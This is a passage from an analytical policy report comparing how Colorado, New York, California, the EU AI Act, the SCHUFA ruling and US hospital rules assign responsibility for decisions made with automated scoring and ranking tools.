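- explain an unfavourable decision in plain language within 30 days, including the tool's part in it;
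- tell the person how to correct wrong personal data, and offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable";
- keep records for three years.

The dropped duties would have required deployers to look for problems before a tool harmed anyone. The new act does not require anyone to test a hiring tool for bias, so Colorado requires less than New York on this point. A rejected applicant should learn why they were rejected, but they cannot tell from one letter that a tool turns down older applicants twice as often as younger ones.

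The act covers employers of every size, along with landlords, lenders and public agencies. Hospitals and others bound by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of it, except when they act as employers.

### When an output "materially influences" a decision

The duties apply when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision about a person's access to a job, home, loan or similar opportunity. The output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people, scoring them or narrowing the options. Clerical uses are exempt, as are tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to read. But a "summary" that calls an applicant a weak communicator is probably not exempt, because the draft rules treat any opinion or characterisation as an inference.

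The act's reach depends heavily on what "trivial" means. In August 2026 the attorney general's office offered two readings in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the stricter reading, a factor is trivial only if its effect on the outcome is trifling, and it does not become trivial because something else mattered more. Under the looser one, a factor may be trivial if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that the looser reading would make it easier for companies to argue that a tool falls outside the act. The department adopted the looser reading in its interim draft of October 6.

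Even the looser reading goes further than New York's law. An employer in New York escapes the law by giving the tool's score the same weight as the recruiter's rating and a written test. In Colorado, the score in that example is not trivial, because no other factor plays a significantly larger role. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes a model notice telling a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores.

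### The presumption, and how to rebut it

Influence happens partly in a recruiter's head, where no investigator can look. The draft rules deal with this by presuming it. An output counts as having materially influenced a decision if:

1. it concerns the person whom the decision is about;
2. the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, or it screened the information that reached them;
3. the outcome is consistent with it.

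A deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the looser standard, as the department published it in August, the deployer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information fits the outcome, and that the decision-maker had the knowledge and authority to decide on that basis. Under the October draft, it can also point to cut-offs that the employer applies consistently, such as a minimum grade average, and to other records made at the time. Under the stricter standard, the deployer could have shown that the decision-maker wrote down a judgement before seeing the output, never saw the output, or decided against it.

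The presumption makes it riskier for an employer to decide for itself that the law doesn't cover its tool. A New York employer that publishes nothing gives the city's agency little evidence to act on. A Colorado employer could still decide privately that its tool is outside the act, but if the attorney general investigated, the employer would need evidence about how it treated the applicants it rejected. Something would have to prompt that investigation, though. Deployers must tell consumers about a covered tool but need not report it to the attorney general, and an employer that has decided its tool isn't covered will probably tell nobody.

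Business groups dislike the third condition most. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the condition confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the tool's conclusion still triggers the presumption, so the rule penalises accurate tools. Crenshaw added that the rule removes much of the reason to pay for human review, since the presumption applies either way.

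Crenshaw's point about causation is right, and the case for it is stronger than Crenshaw made it. Suppose 400 people apply for ten interview places. A tool picks ten, and a recruiter who has never seen the tool's list also picks ten. If the choices are unrelated, they still agree on about 95% of the applicants, because almost everyone is rejected both times. Matching the outcome is therefore very weak evidence of influence. But the same calculation undercuts the complaint about accuracy. A worthless tool would match about 95% of outcomes and a perfect one 100%, so accuracy adds little to an employer's exposure. The presumption mostly arises when the decision-maker is allowed to see the ranking.

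The worry about human review seems overstated for a similar reason. The employer has its rebuttal if the recruiter reads the résumé and can explain the rejection, but not if the recruiter only glances at a score and agrees with it, which is hardly a kind of review worth encouraging. Employers' complaint about proof is fair, since they may need a record for each of 390 rejected people. The Chamber would drop the matching condition and make the decision-maker's independent review, knowledge and authority the test.

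Consumer groups think the draft is already too generous. EPIC, a privacy organisation, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments that called the rules a positive step but pointed to provisions deployers could use to evade responsibility. The provision on rebuttal evidence is a likely example, because the deployer writes that evidence. An employer could add a box to its hiring software marked "I reviewed this application independently" and have recruiters tick it 390 times. Edelman's research on workplace discrimination policies gives some reason to expect that investigators would come to accept the box. A judgement time-stamped before the tool's output would be harder to fake, and the stricter standard listed this kind of evidence first.

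### Human review on request

A person who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which happens only on request. The act requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, looks at the primary evidence, knows the tool's purpose and limits, and "does not default to the system output".

The August draft adds that, where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer or retaliate, and no automated decision tool may assist. The deployer must answer within 45 days and give reasons specific to the person's evidence. It must also record who did the review, with time stamps, which would let an investigator spot a review that lasted only 20 seconds.

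The reviewer's task depends on what may have gone wrong. In one of the department's examples, a tool predicts that a tenant won't pay rent, partly because of recorded lease violations. The tenant replies that an investigation had cleared them of some of these. The tool never had that information, so rerunning it wouldn't help, and the reviewer must consider the new evidence. In another example, a shop's credit card system rejects a customer whose credit score is below the card's threshold. The reviewer can stop after confirming that the system worked as intended, so a review can satisfy the draft without anyone asking whether the threshold was sensible.

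The words "commercially reasonable" leave deployers considerable discretion. The draft lists the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the deployer's size among the factors, and puts the burden of proof on the deployer. It presumes that review is reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A missed job interview may not qualify. If a tenth of the 390 rejected applicants asked for review and each review took 15 minutes, the employer would need about ten hours of trained staff time, a modest amount for a large company but awkward for a small one. Crenshaw objected that the October version was still more prescriptive than the act. The best evidence on whether reviewers of this kind catch errors comes from police and judges.

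### California's higher bar

California's rules come from regulations under its consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a comparison written for an association of privacy professionals, explains that they apply only to tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they:

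1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employer that meets all three parts has no duties under these rules, however much the output influenced the person. In Colorado, by contrast, a human reviewer may not be enough to exempt a tool from the law, according to an analysis by the law firm Mintz summarised in PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's and asked the department to raise it.

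The October draft has narrowed that gap. Its looser standard relies on independent review, knowledge and authority, much like the three parts of California's definition. But in Colorado a deployer must prove these facts to rebut a presumption, while a California employer can apply the definition to itself and conclude that it has no automated tool to report.

California also leaves out smaller businesses. A company is covered only if it has roughly $28 million in annual revenue, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Covered companies owe people more in some respects. They must explain how the tool works and what the alternative is before using it, and they must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

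Many employers may not have to offer the opt-out and appeal, because these do not apply to a tool used only to assess ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception would be wise to test the tool, since it may later have to show that the tool meets both conditions.

### One ranked list under three laws

The employer in the earlier example uses software to rank its 400 applicants' résumés. A recruiter with one afternoon skims the list, opens the top 40 résumés and invites ten people to interview. The employer's written procedure describes the ranking as "one factor among several". In this example, the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply.

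| | New York City | California | Colorado (October draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question that decides coverage | Was the ranking the only criterion, the weightiest, or used to overrule the others? | Did a person with skill and authority also analyse other relevant information? | Was the ranking more than a trivial factor, and did it affect the outcome? |
| 360 people whose résumés nobody opened | Covered | Covered | Presumed covered, with little to rebut it |
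| 30 people whose résumés the recruiter read and rejected | Depends on the weight of the ranking | Probably not covered | Possibly presumed covered, but notes on the résumés could rebut it |

For the 360, the ranking was the whole decision, so all three definitions fit. The employer may still convince itself that they don't. In New York, its lawyers can point to the written procedure. In California, they can argue that the recruiter understood the list and had the ability and full authority to open any résumé. That argument looks weak, because the test requires reviewing other information, not just having access to it, but nobody outside the company is likely to hear it. Colorado's presumption is harder to argue away. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, advice from a law firm, concludes that it would apply to a recruiter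 who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

The answer is less clear for the 30 applicants the tool placed in the top tenth. With only ten places, rejecting the person ranked 25th may or may not be "consistent" with that rank. If it is, the employer would have to use the recruiter's notes on the résumé as its defence.

The employer could also have the recruiter read all 400 résumés and record a view of each applicant before looking at the ranking. It would then have a good case that none of the three laws applied, as long as the ranking did not overrule the recruiter. But at a minute per résumé, the reading would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the employer would lose most of the time it bought the software to save. Lipsky's work on caseloads suggests that few recruiters would keep this up for long.

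### Enforcement on hold

Colorado's rules may have little force at first. After xAI sued, the state agreed to pause enforcement, and *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), a federal magistrate judge's ruling of April 27, made the pause binding. The attorney general may not enforce the 2024 act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general also may not open investigations into those violations. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make its request. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that enforcement was still suspended.

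If the department adopts final rules on December 31, 2026, xAI could file as late as January 28. Under the order, if the court then ruled on April 1, the attorney general could never pursue violations that took place before April 16. Nobody else can enforce the act's notice and review duties. If xAI wins its injunction, the gap in enforcement could last much longer, but it may need new arguments because its original complaint attacked duties that the new act has largely dropped.

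The department had not issued final rules when it held its public hearing on October 26, although the act requires them by January 1. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups objected to the tight timetable at the hearing. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already offered some reassurance in a letter accompanying the October draft, which stated that the office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that the promise is not binding and leaves both terms undefined. Companies therefore cannot rely on leniency, and applicants cannot rely on strict enforcement either.

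Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would probably be slow. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the new work in the budget year that includes the act's first six months, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Whether the vendor answers too

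The duties in New York fall entirely on employers. A federal case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing whether a vendor can also be liable under discrimination laws that long predate hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

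Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers choose whom to hire. But federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that when employers hand over a task they have traditionally done themselves, such as rejecting applicants, the company that performs it may be their agent, even if it uses software to do so. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which sorts applicants as the employer instructs and takes no part in deciding. She dismissed the separate claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated on purpose.

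In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action. People aged 40 and over could join if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and its tools had not recommended them. The group may be enormous, because Workday told the court that employers using its tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. Both rulings concern who can be sued and who can take part, and neither found that the software discriminates.

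The agent theory depends on much the same facts as the definitions of use. If a recruiter reads every résumé and decides, the vendor has a good argument that it decided nothing. If the recruiter opens only the top 40, the vendor looks more like an agent and the employer looks more like a user of a covered tool. Employer and vendor therefore both benefit from records showing that the recruiter made the decision. California's civil rights regulations include a similar idea. Since October 2025, they have counted a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, including when it uses an automated system.

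In a discrimination case under state law, Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires the court to allocate fault between the deployer, such as an employer, and the "developer", a term that includes vendors, according to how much each was to blame. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the vendor 40% at fault, the vendor would owe $40,000 and the employer $60,000. Unless existing law provides otherwise, neither has to cover the other's share, so an applicant could lose $40,000 if the vendor went bankrupt. Applicants can bring these cases themselves, so the pause on enforcement by the attorney general should matter less in them.

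A common way to shift liability is for a vendor with bargaining power to write a contract that makes the customer pay whatever the vendor owes in a lawsuit. Colorado now also voids such a clause where it covers a party's own discriminatory acts, though either party may still buy insurance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

A vendor can still protect itself through what it tells customers, because it is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. A vendor might therefore write in its manual that nobody should reject an applicant on the ranking alone, while knowing that busy recruiters will do so anyway. The manual would offer little protection if the vendor's sales staff had promised that the tool "cuts 400 résumés to 40", because marketing a use is enough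 to make the vendor liable for it.

The act is least clear about tools that the deployer never operates. For example, a staffing agency might use software to rank 400 applicants and pass the names of ten to an employer, which hires from that list. In August the department asked the public whether the agency or the employer should send the rejection notices and handle appeals. The other 390 applicants may have dealt only with the agency and may not know which employer to ask.

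## The EU AI Act: duties placed on the organisations that use high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to how risky their intended use is. It bans a few uses and leaves most others alone. Most of the duties it places on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety parts of products that other EU law already covers, such as medical devices. The rest are used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, university admissions, public benefits, credit scoring and policing.

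Coverage in New York and Colorado depends on how much a tool's output counted in a decision. Under the AI Act it depends first on the tool's intended purpose, so an employer cannot avoid coverage by giving a score less weight. The company that makes the tool can still exclude a system on the high-risk list by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, but never if the system profiles people. The company must write down its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. New York employers leave no such record when they decide that the law does not cover them.

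The Act calls the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name the "provider". For a finished tool, this is the vendor. The provider has the heavier duties. It must run a quality management system, put each high-risk system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's technical requirements), and keep the documentation. The duties of the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, concern how it uses the system, and several require it to follow the provider's written instructions. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the relevant articles as amended in July 2026.

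### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

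A deployer could easily change a system's intended purpose by accident. Suppose a university pays for a general-purpose chatbot so that its admissions office can draft letters, and an admissions officer pastes in 300 personal statements and asks the chatbot to rank them. Assessing applicants for admission is on the Annex III list, so the university has arguably become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to carry out a conformity assessment, which it has no means of doing. It is unclear whether one employee's action is enough to change the intended purpose, but a written instruction from the head of admissions probably would be.

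The original provider must then help the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out these items and added fines for withholding them. But the original provider does not have to help if it "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a model supplier's usage policy may be enough to meet this condition.

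This exemption gives every model supplier a reason to forbid high-risk uses, which leaves the customer with the provider's duties but not its documents. There is still a fair argument for it, since a company that forbade a use should not have to support it. Article 25 does prevent a deployer from rebuilding a tool and then holding the original vendor responsible for the result.

### What every deployer must do

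Article 26 applies to public and private deployers of high-risk systems alike. They must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control those data;
- monitor the system as the instructions describe;
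- suspend it, and alert the provider and the national authority, if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed;
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months;
- inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them at work;
- inform people when an Annex III system makes a decision about them or assists in making one.

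After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider first and then the authority. This order makes some sense because the provider can warn its other customers, but it also means the company with the most to lose learns of the problem before the regulator.

Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. It does not limit how many cases one person may oversee or set a minimum time for each. Banks get further leeway, because they fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

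### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a system could affect people's rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private company that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to make this assessment, although hiring is on the Annex III list. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, are exempt.

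Under Article 27, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups it is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks to those groups, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national authority but doesn't need approval to go ahead. The article does not set a level of risk above which the system may not be used.

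In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one carried out by the provider. Since July 2026 it may also copy in parts of the impact assessment that EU data protection law already requires. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Act, must develop a questionnaire for deployers and an automated tool to help them complete it. These options save a small town hall from writing the same thing twice, but they also make it easier to comply on paper without thinking about local applicants.

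### A benefits office works through its duties

Suppose a city benefits office receives 12,000 applications a year for housing support. It licenses software that estimates whether each applicant is eligible, and caseworkers review the 1,200 applications that the software recommends refusing.

| Duty | What the office takes from the provider | What the office judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The system's entry in the EU database | Very little: without an entry, it may not use the system |
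| Human oversight | Recommended oversight measures | Who is competent, and how much time they get |
| Input data | The purpose and population the tool was built for | Whether its own data are "sufficiently representative" |
| Monitoring | What to watch for | Whether a warning sign is serious enough to suspend the tool |
| Impact assessment | Known risks | Which local groups are at risk, and when the assessment is out of date |
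| Notice to applicants | Nothing | When and how to tell them |

Registration is the easiest duty to check, because anyone can see whether the database has an entry. Oversight is much harder to check. If caseworkers spend 20 minutes on each recommended refusal, the office needs 400 hours a year, and if they spend five minutes, it needs 100. In either case, it could name a trained overseer with the authority to reject the recommendation. An inspector might argue that five minutes does not amount to the "necessary support", but the Act gives no figure. Lipsky's work suggests that the time will shrink when applications rise, and experiments with police and judges give a better idea of what such reviewers catch.

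The office depends most on the provider when its applicants differ from the people whose records were used to build the tool. The provider may have used records from a city where most people earn a fixed monthly wage, while this office serves many seasonal workers whose income varies. If the instructions describe this limitation, the office can send seasonal workers' applications straight to a caseworker. Otherwise, the office would have to discover the problem itself, and Article 26 doesn't explicitly require it to evaluate the tool on its own applicants.

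Testing for bias also requires sensitive data, which New York's auditors often lacked and EU law restricts. A new Article 4a lets deployers process data such as ethnicity to check for bias, if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article states that deployers are not obliged to run such checks.

The office also has some reason not to compare the groups. If it finds that the tool wrongly recommends refusing seasonal workers, it may have to suspend the tool and process 12,000 applications by hand. If it never makes the comparison, it can truthfully report that it had no reason to suspect a risk.

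Applicants should at least learn that software was involved. But if one of them appeals seven months later, the office may already have deleted the log of the software's recommendation, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

### The delay, and the softer duty on AI literacy

None of the duties in Articles 25 to 27 applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to systems listed in Annex III. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, they will now apply from August 2, 2028.

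Many systems will have longer to comply. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but private deployers have no such final date. If the benefits office's tool goes on sale in November 2027, the office could have until August 2030 to comply. A private employer whose hiring tool went on sale that month might never have to, as long as the vendor doesn't change the design significantly. The original Act had a similar grace period, but the delay gives providers 16 more months to put Annex III systems on the market and qualify for it.

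The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not. The earlier version required them to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know and whom the system affects. Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual.

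The legislators relaxed the duty because they thought a strict one did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most. The new wording is easier to satisfy. A deployer that shows its staff a short video has taken a measure, and an inspector would struggle to prove that it was too little. Article 26 will require overseers of high-risk systems to have competence and training, but until December 2027 the benefits office has only the weaker duty.

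The main argument for the delay is that organisations did not have what they needed to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on providers' quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Many governments had not appointed authorities either. According to the Omnibus, keeping to the original date would have raised costs without justification. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reported that banks welcomed the extra time, though from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

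This argument is strong for providers and for the deployer's duties that depend on a provider's instructions, but weaker for the deployer's other duties. The benefits office needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software assessed them, or to keep its logs for six months. Legislators could have postponed the technical requirements and let these simpler duties begin. Instead, people assessed by these systems will wait at least 16 more months for a right to be told, largely because standards bodies and governments were late. The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, deployers will be in much the same position in December 2027.

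### Who will check

Each member state had until August 2, 2025, to appoint the market surveillance authorities that will supervise most deployers. By June 17, 2026, nine of the 27 states had appointed both these and the separate authorities that approve outside assessors, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Twelve had completed part of the process, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had appointed neither.

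States have also chosen very different enforcement structures. Cyprus made its communications commissioner solely responsible, while Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies. Euronews reported in September 2025 that the Irish government described itself as one of the few fully ready to enforce the Act. However, the national office that would coordinate those bodies was not due until August 2026. Existing regulators know their own sectors, which should help when they inspect a bank or a hospital, but two deployers with the same tool may face quite different inspectors. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement for this reason.

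Denmark's experience suggests that naming authorities in law may not settle who supervises every rule. The Future of Life Institute counted Denmark among the nine because a 2025 law had named its authorities. Yet when the Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, the responsible ministry could not say who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill to decide this had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry objected that companies, unlike the government, could not put off compliance until the next parliamentary year.

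This supports the case for delay, because the duties on high-risk systems would have started with the same gap in Denmark and wider gaps elsewhere. It also suggests that a later date alone does not make member states appoint authorities.

The authorities will partly depend on complaints to enforce the Act. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals an "essential contribution" to enforcement. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, whether or not it affected them. But, as in New York, people who were never told about a tool are unlikely to complain about it. The authorities can also investigate without a complaint, and can demand documents, data and source code from providers.

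Other public bodies could fill part of the gap. All 27 states have named authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. These authorities may obtain documents that the Act requires, but under the Omnibus they must request the documents through the market surveillance authority. In a state that has not appointed one, an equality body that wants to see the benefits office's impact assessment has to rely on its powers under other laws.

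Supervision may also be split between the EU and national authorities. If one company builds both a general-purpose model and a tool based on it, the AI Office in Brussels generally supervises the company, while the national authority supervises the benefits office that uses the tool. A national inspector who suspects the tool is at fault can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

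### The SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already limits one way of shifting blame, and the delay does not affect it. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's highest court had to decide who makes such a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

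The case began when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the court calls OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

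In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the Court of Justice had ruled the other way, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

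An agency in this position may produce scores only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It must also give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

Under the ruling, the company that produced the score can no longer avoid responsibility just by saying that its client made the decision. The ruling does not clear the client, whose own refusal may also count as an automated decision. The agent theory in the *Workday* case would have a similar effect in the United States if it succeeds.

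Under the ruling, whether a SCHUFA score counts as a decision still depends on how the recipient uses it. The score may be a decision if a bank rejects everyone below a cut-off, but only information if the bank's staff weigh other evidence. SCHUFA may not know how a particular bank uses its scores.

The SCHUFA ruling helps most where a separate company calculates the score. A benefits office that runs the software itself, on its own applicants' data, could not pass responsibility to the vendor as SCHUFA tried to do with the banks. If its caseworkers accept nearly every recommended refusal, a court could well treat the recommendation as the decision, even though a person signed each letter.

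## Hospitals: who tests the model before it is used on patients

American hospitals also act on scores that another company calculates. A patient-risk model uses a patient's electronic record to estimate how likely they are to become seriously ill, fall, or return to hospital within a month. The company that sells the hospital its record software often supplies the model. No federal rule expressly requires a hospital to test the model on its own patients before staff rely on it. Two sets of rules have pushed hospitals toward such testing, but the government is withdrawing much of one at the end of December 2026.

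### The sepsis model that did worse than advertised

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital record software, built a model to warn staff of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospitals published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

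The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The result in Michigan was 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on how to evaluate AI in healthcare, describes as far below the advertised performance.

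Most of the model's alerts were false alarms. At the alert threshold the researchers used, it flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which about one in eight involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Doctors had often already spotted the cases it caught. Only 183 of the flagged stays, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most prediction failures in healthcare AI to differences between the patients a model is evaluated on and those it is later used on. Some differences are medical, such as how old or ill the patients are. Others come from how a hospital works. If doctors in one hospital order a certain blood test only when they already suspect sepsis, a model trained there may learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign, even though the order is not evidence of sepsis in a hospital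 that runs the test on everyone.

A model can also be less useful at a hospital where fewer patients have the condition, even if it is just as good at telling who has it. Suppose the sepsis model is used at a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, and it catches the same share of sepsis cases and raises false alarms for the same share of other patients as in Michigan. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag about 7 of the 20 with sepsis and 167 of the 980 without it. About one alert in 25 would be right, compared with one in eight in Michigan, and the hospital could only find this out by checking its own records.

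Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures are for the earlier version, so they are not evidence about the current one. The advice was sensible, but it left hospitals with more of the work and more of the blame if they skipped it.

### The duty to make "reasonable efforts"

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every US hospital. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the term covers both software and the flowcharts that staff use to sort patients by urgency.

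Since May 2025 a hospital has had two continuing duties under this part of the rule (45 CFR 92.210):

1. It must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
2. For each of these tools, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using it leads to discrimination.

Neither duty mentions testing. A hospital might satisfy the second by training staff or asking the vendor questions. When HHS issued the rule, it said it might consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. This flexibility is fair to a rural hospital with one IT employee, but it makes it hard for any hospital to know when it has done enough.

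The first duty probably doesn't narrow the list much. Age predicts so many illnesses that a hospital would probably find it in most of its risk models. The duty may also miss some tools that matter. A model that uses the cost of people's past care to estimate how much care they need has no input for race, but it will underestimate the needs of any group that has had trouble getting care. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a model, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for it.

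The rule is still in force, except for its provisions on gender identity, which a federal court struck down in October 2025. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections on race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the remaining ones on sex. The announcement did not mention decision support tools, so the two duties appear to stand. Patients can complain to the department's Office for Civil Rights, but few will know that a score affected their care.

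In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends that hospitals assess tools for bias, monitor them after launch and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance could still matter a good deal, because hospitals take accreditation seriously and inspectors can come to expect what was once only recommended.

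### The end of the federal "model card"

The second set of rules applied to the companies that make record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, so the conditions for certification affect almost all hospitals.

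Since January 2025, a certified product that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, known as source attributes or a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to the agency.

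ONC's final rule, HTI-5, abolishes the cards. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes that duty as including audits of how developers watch for declining performance. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not just from dropping the cards.

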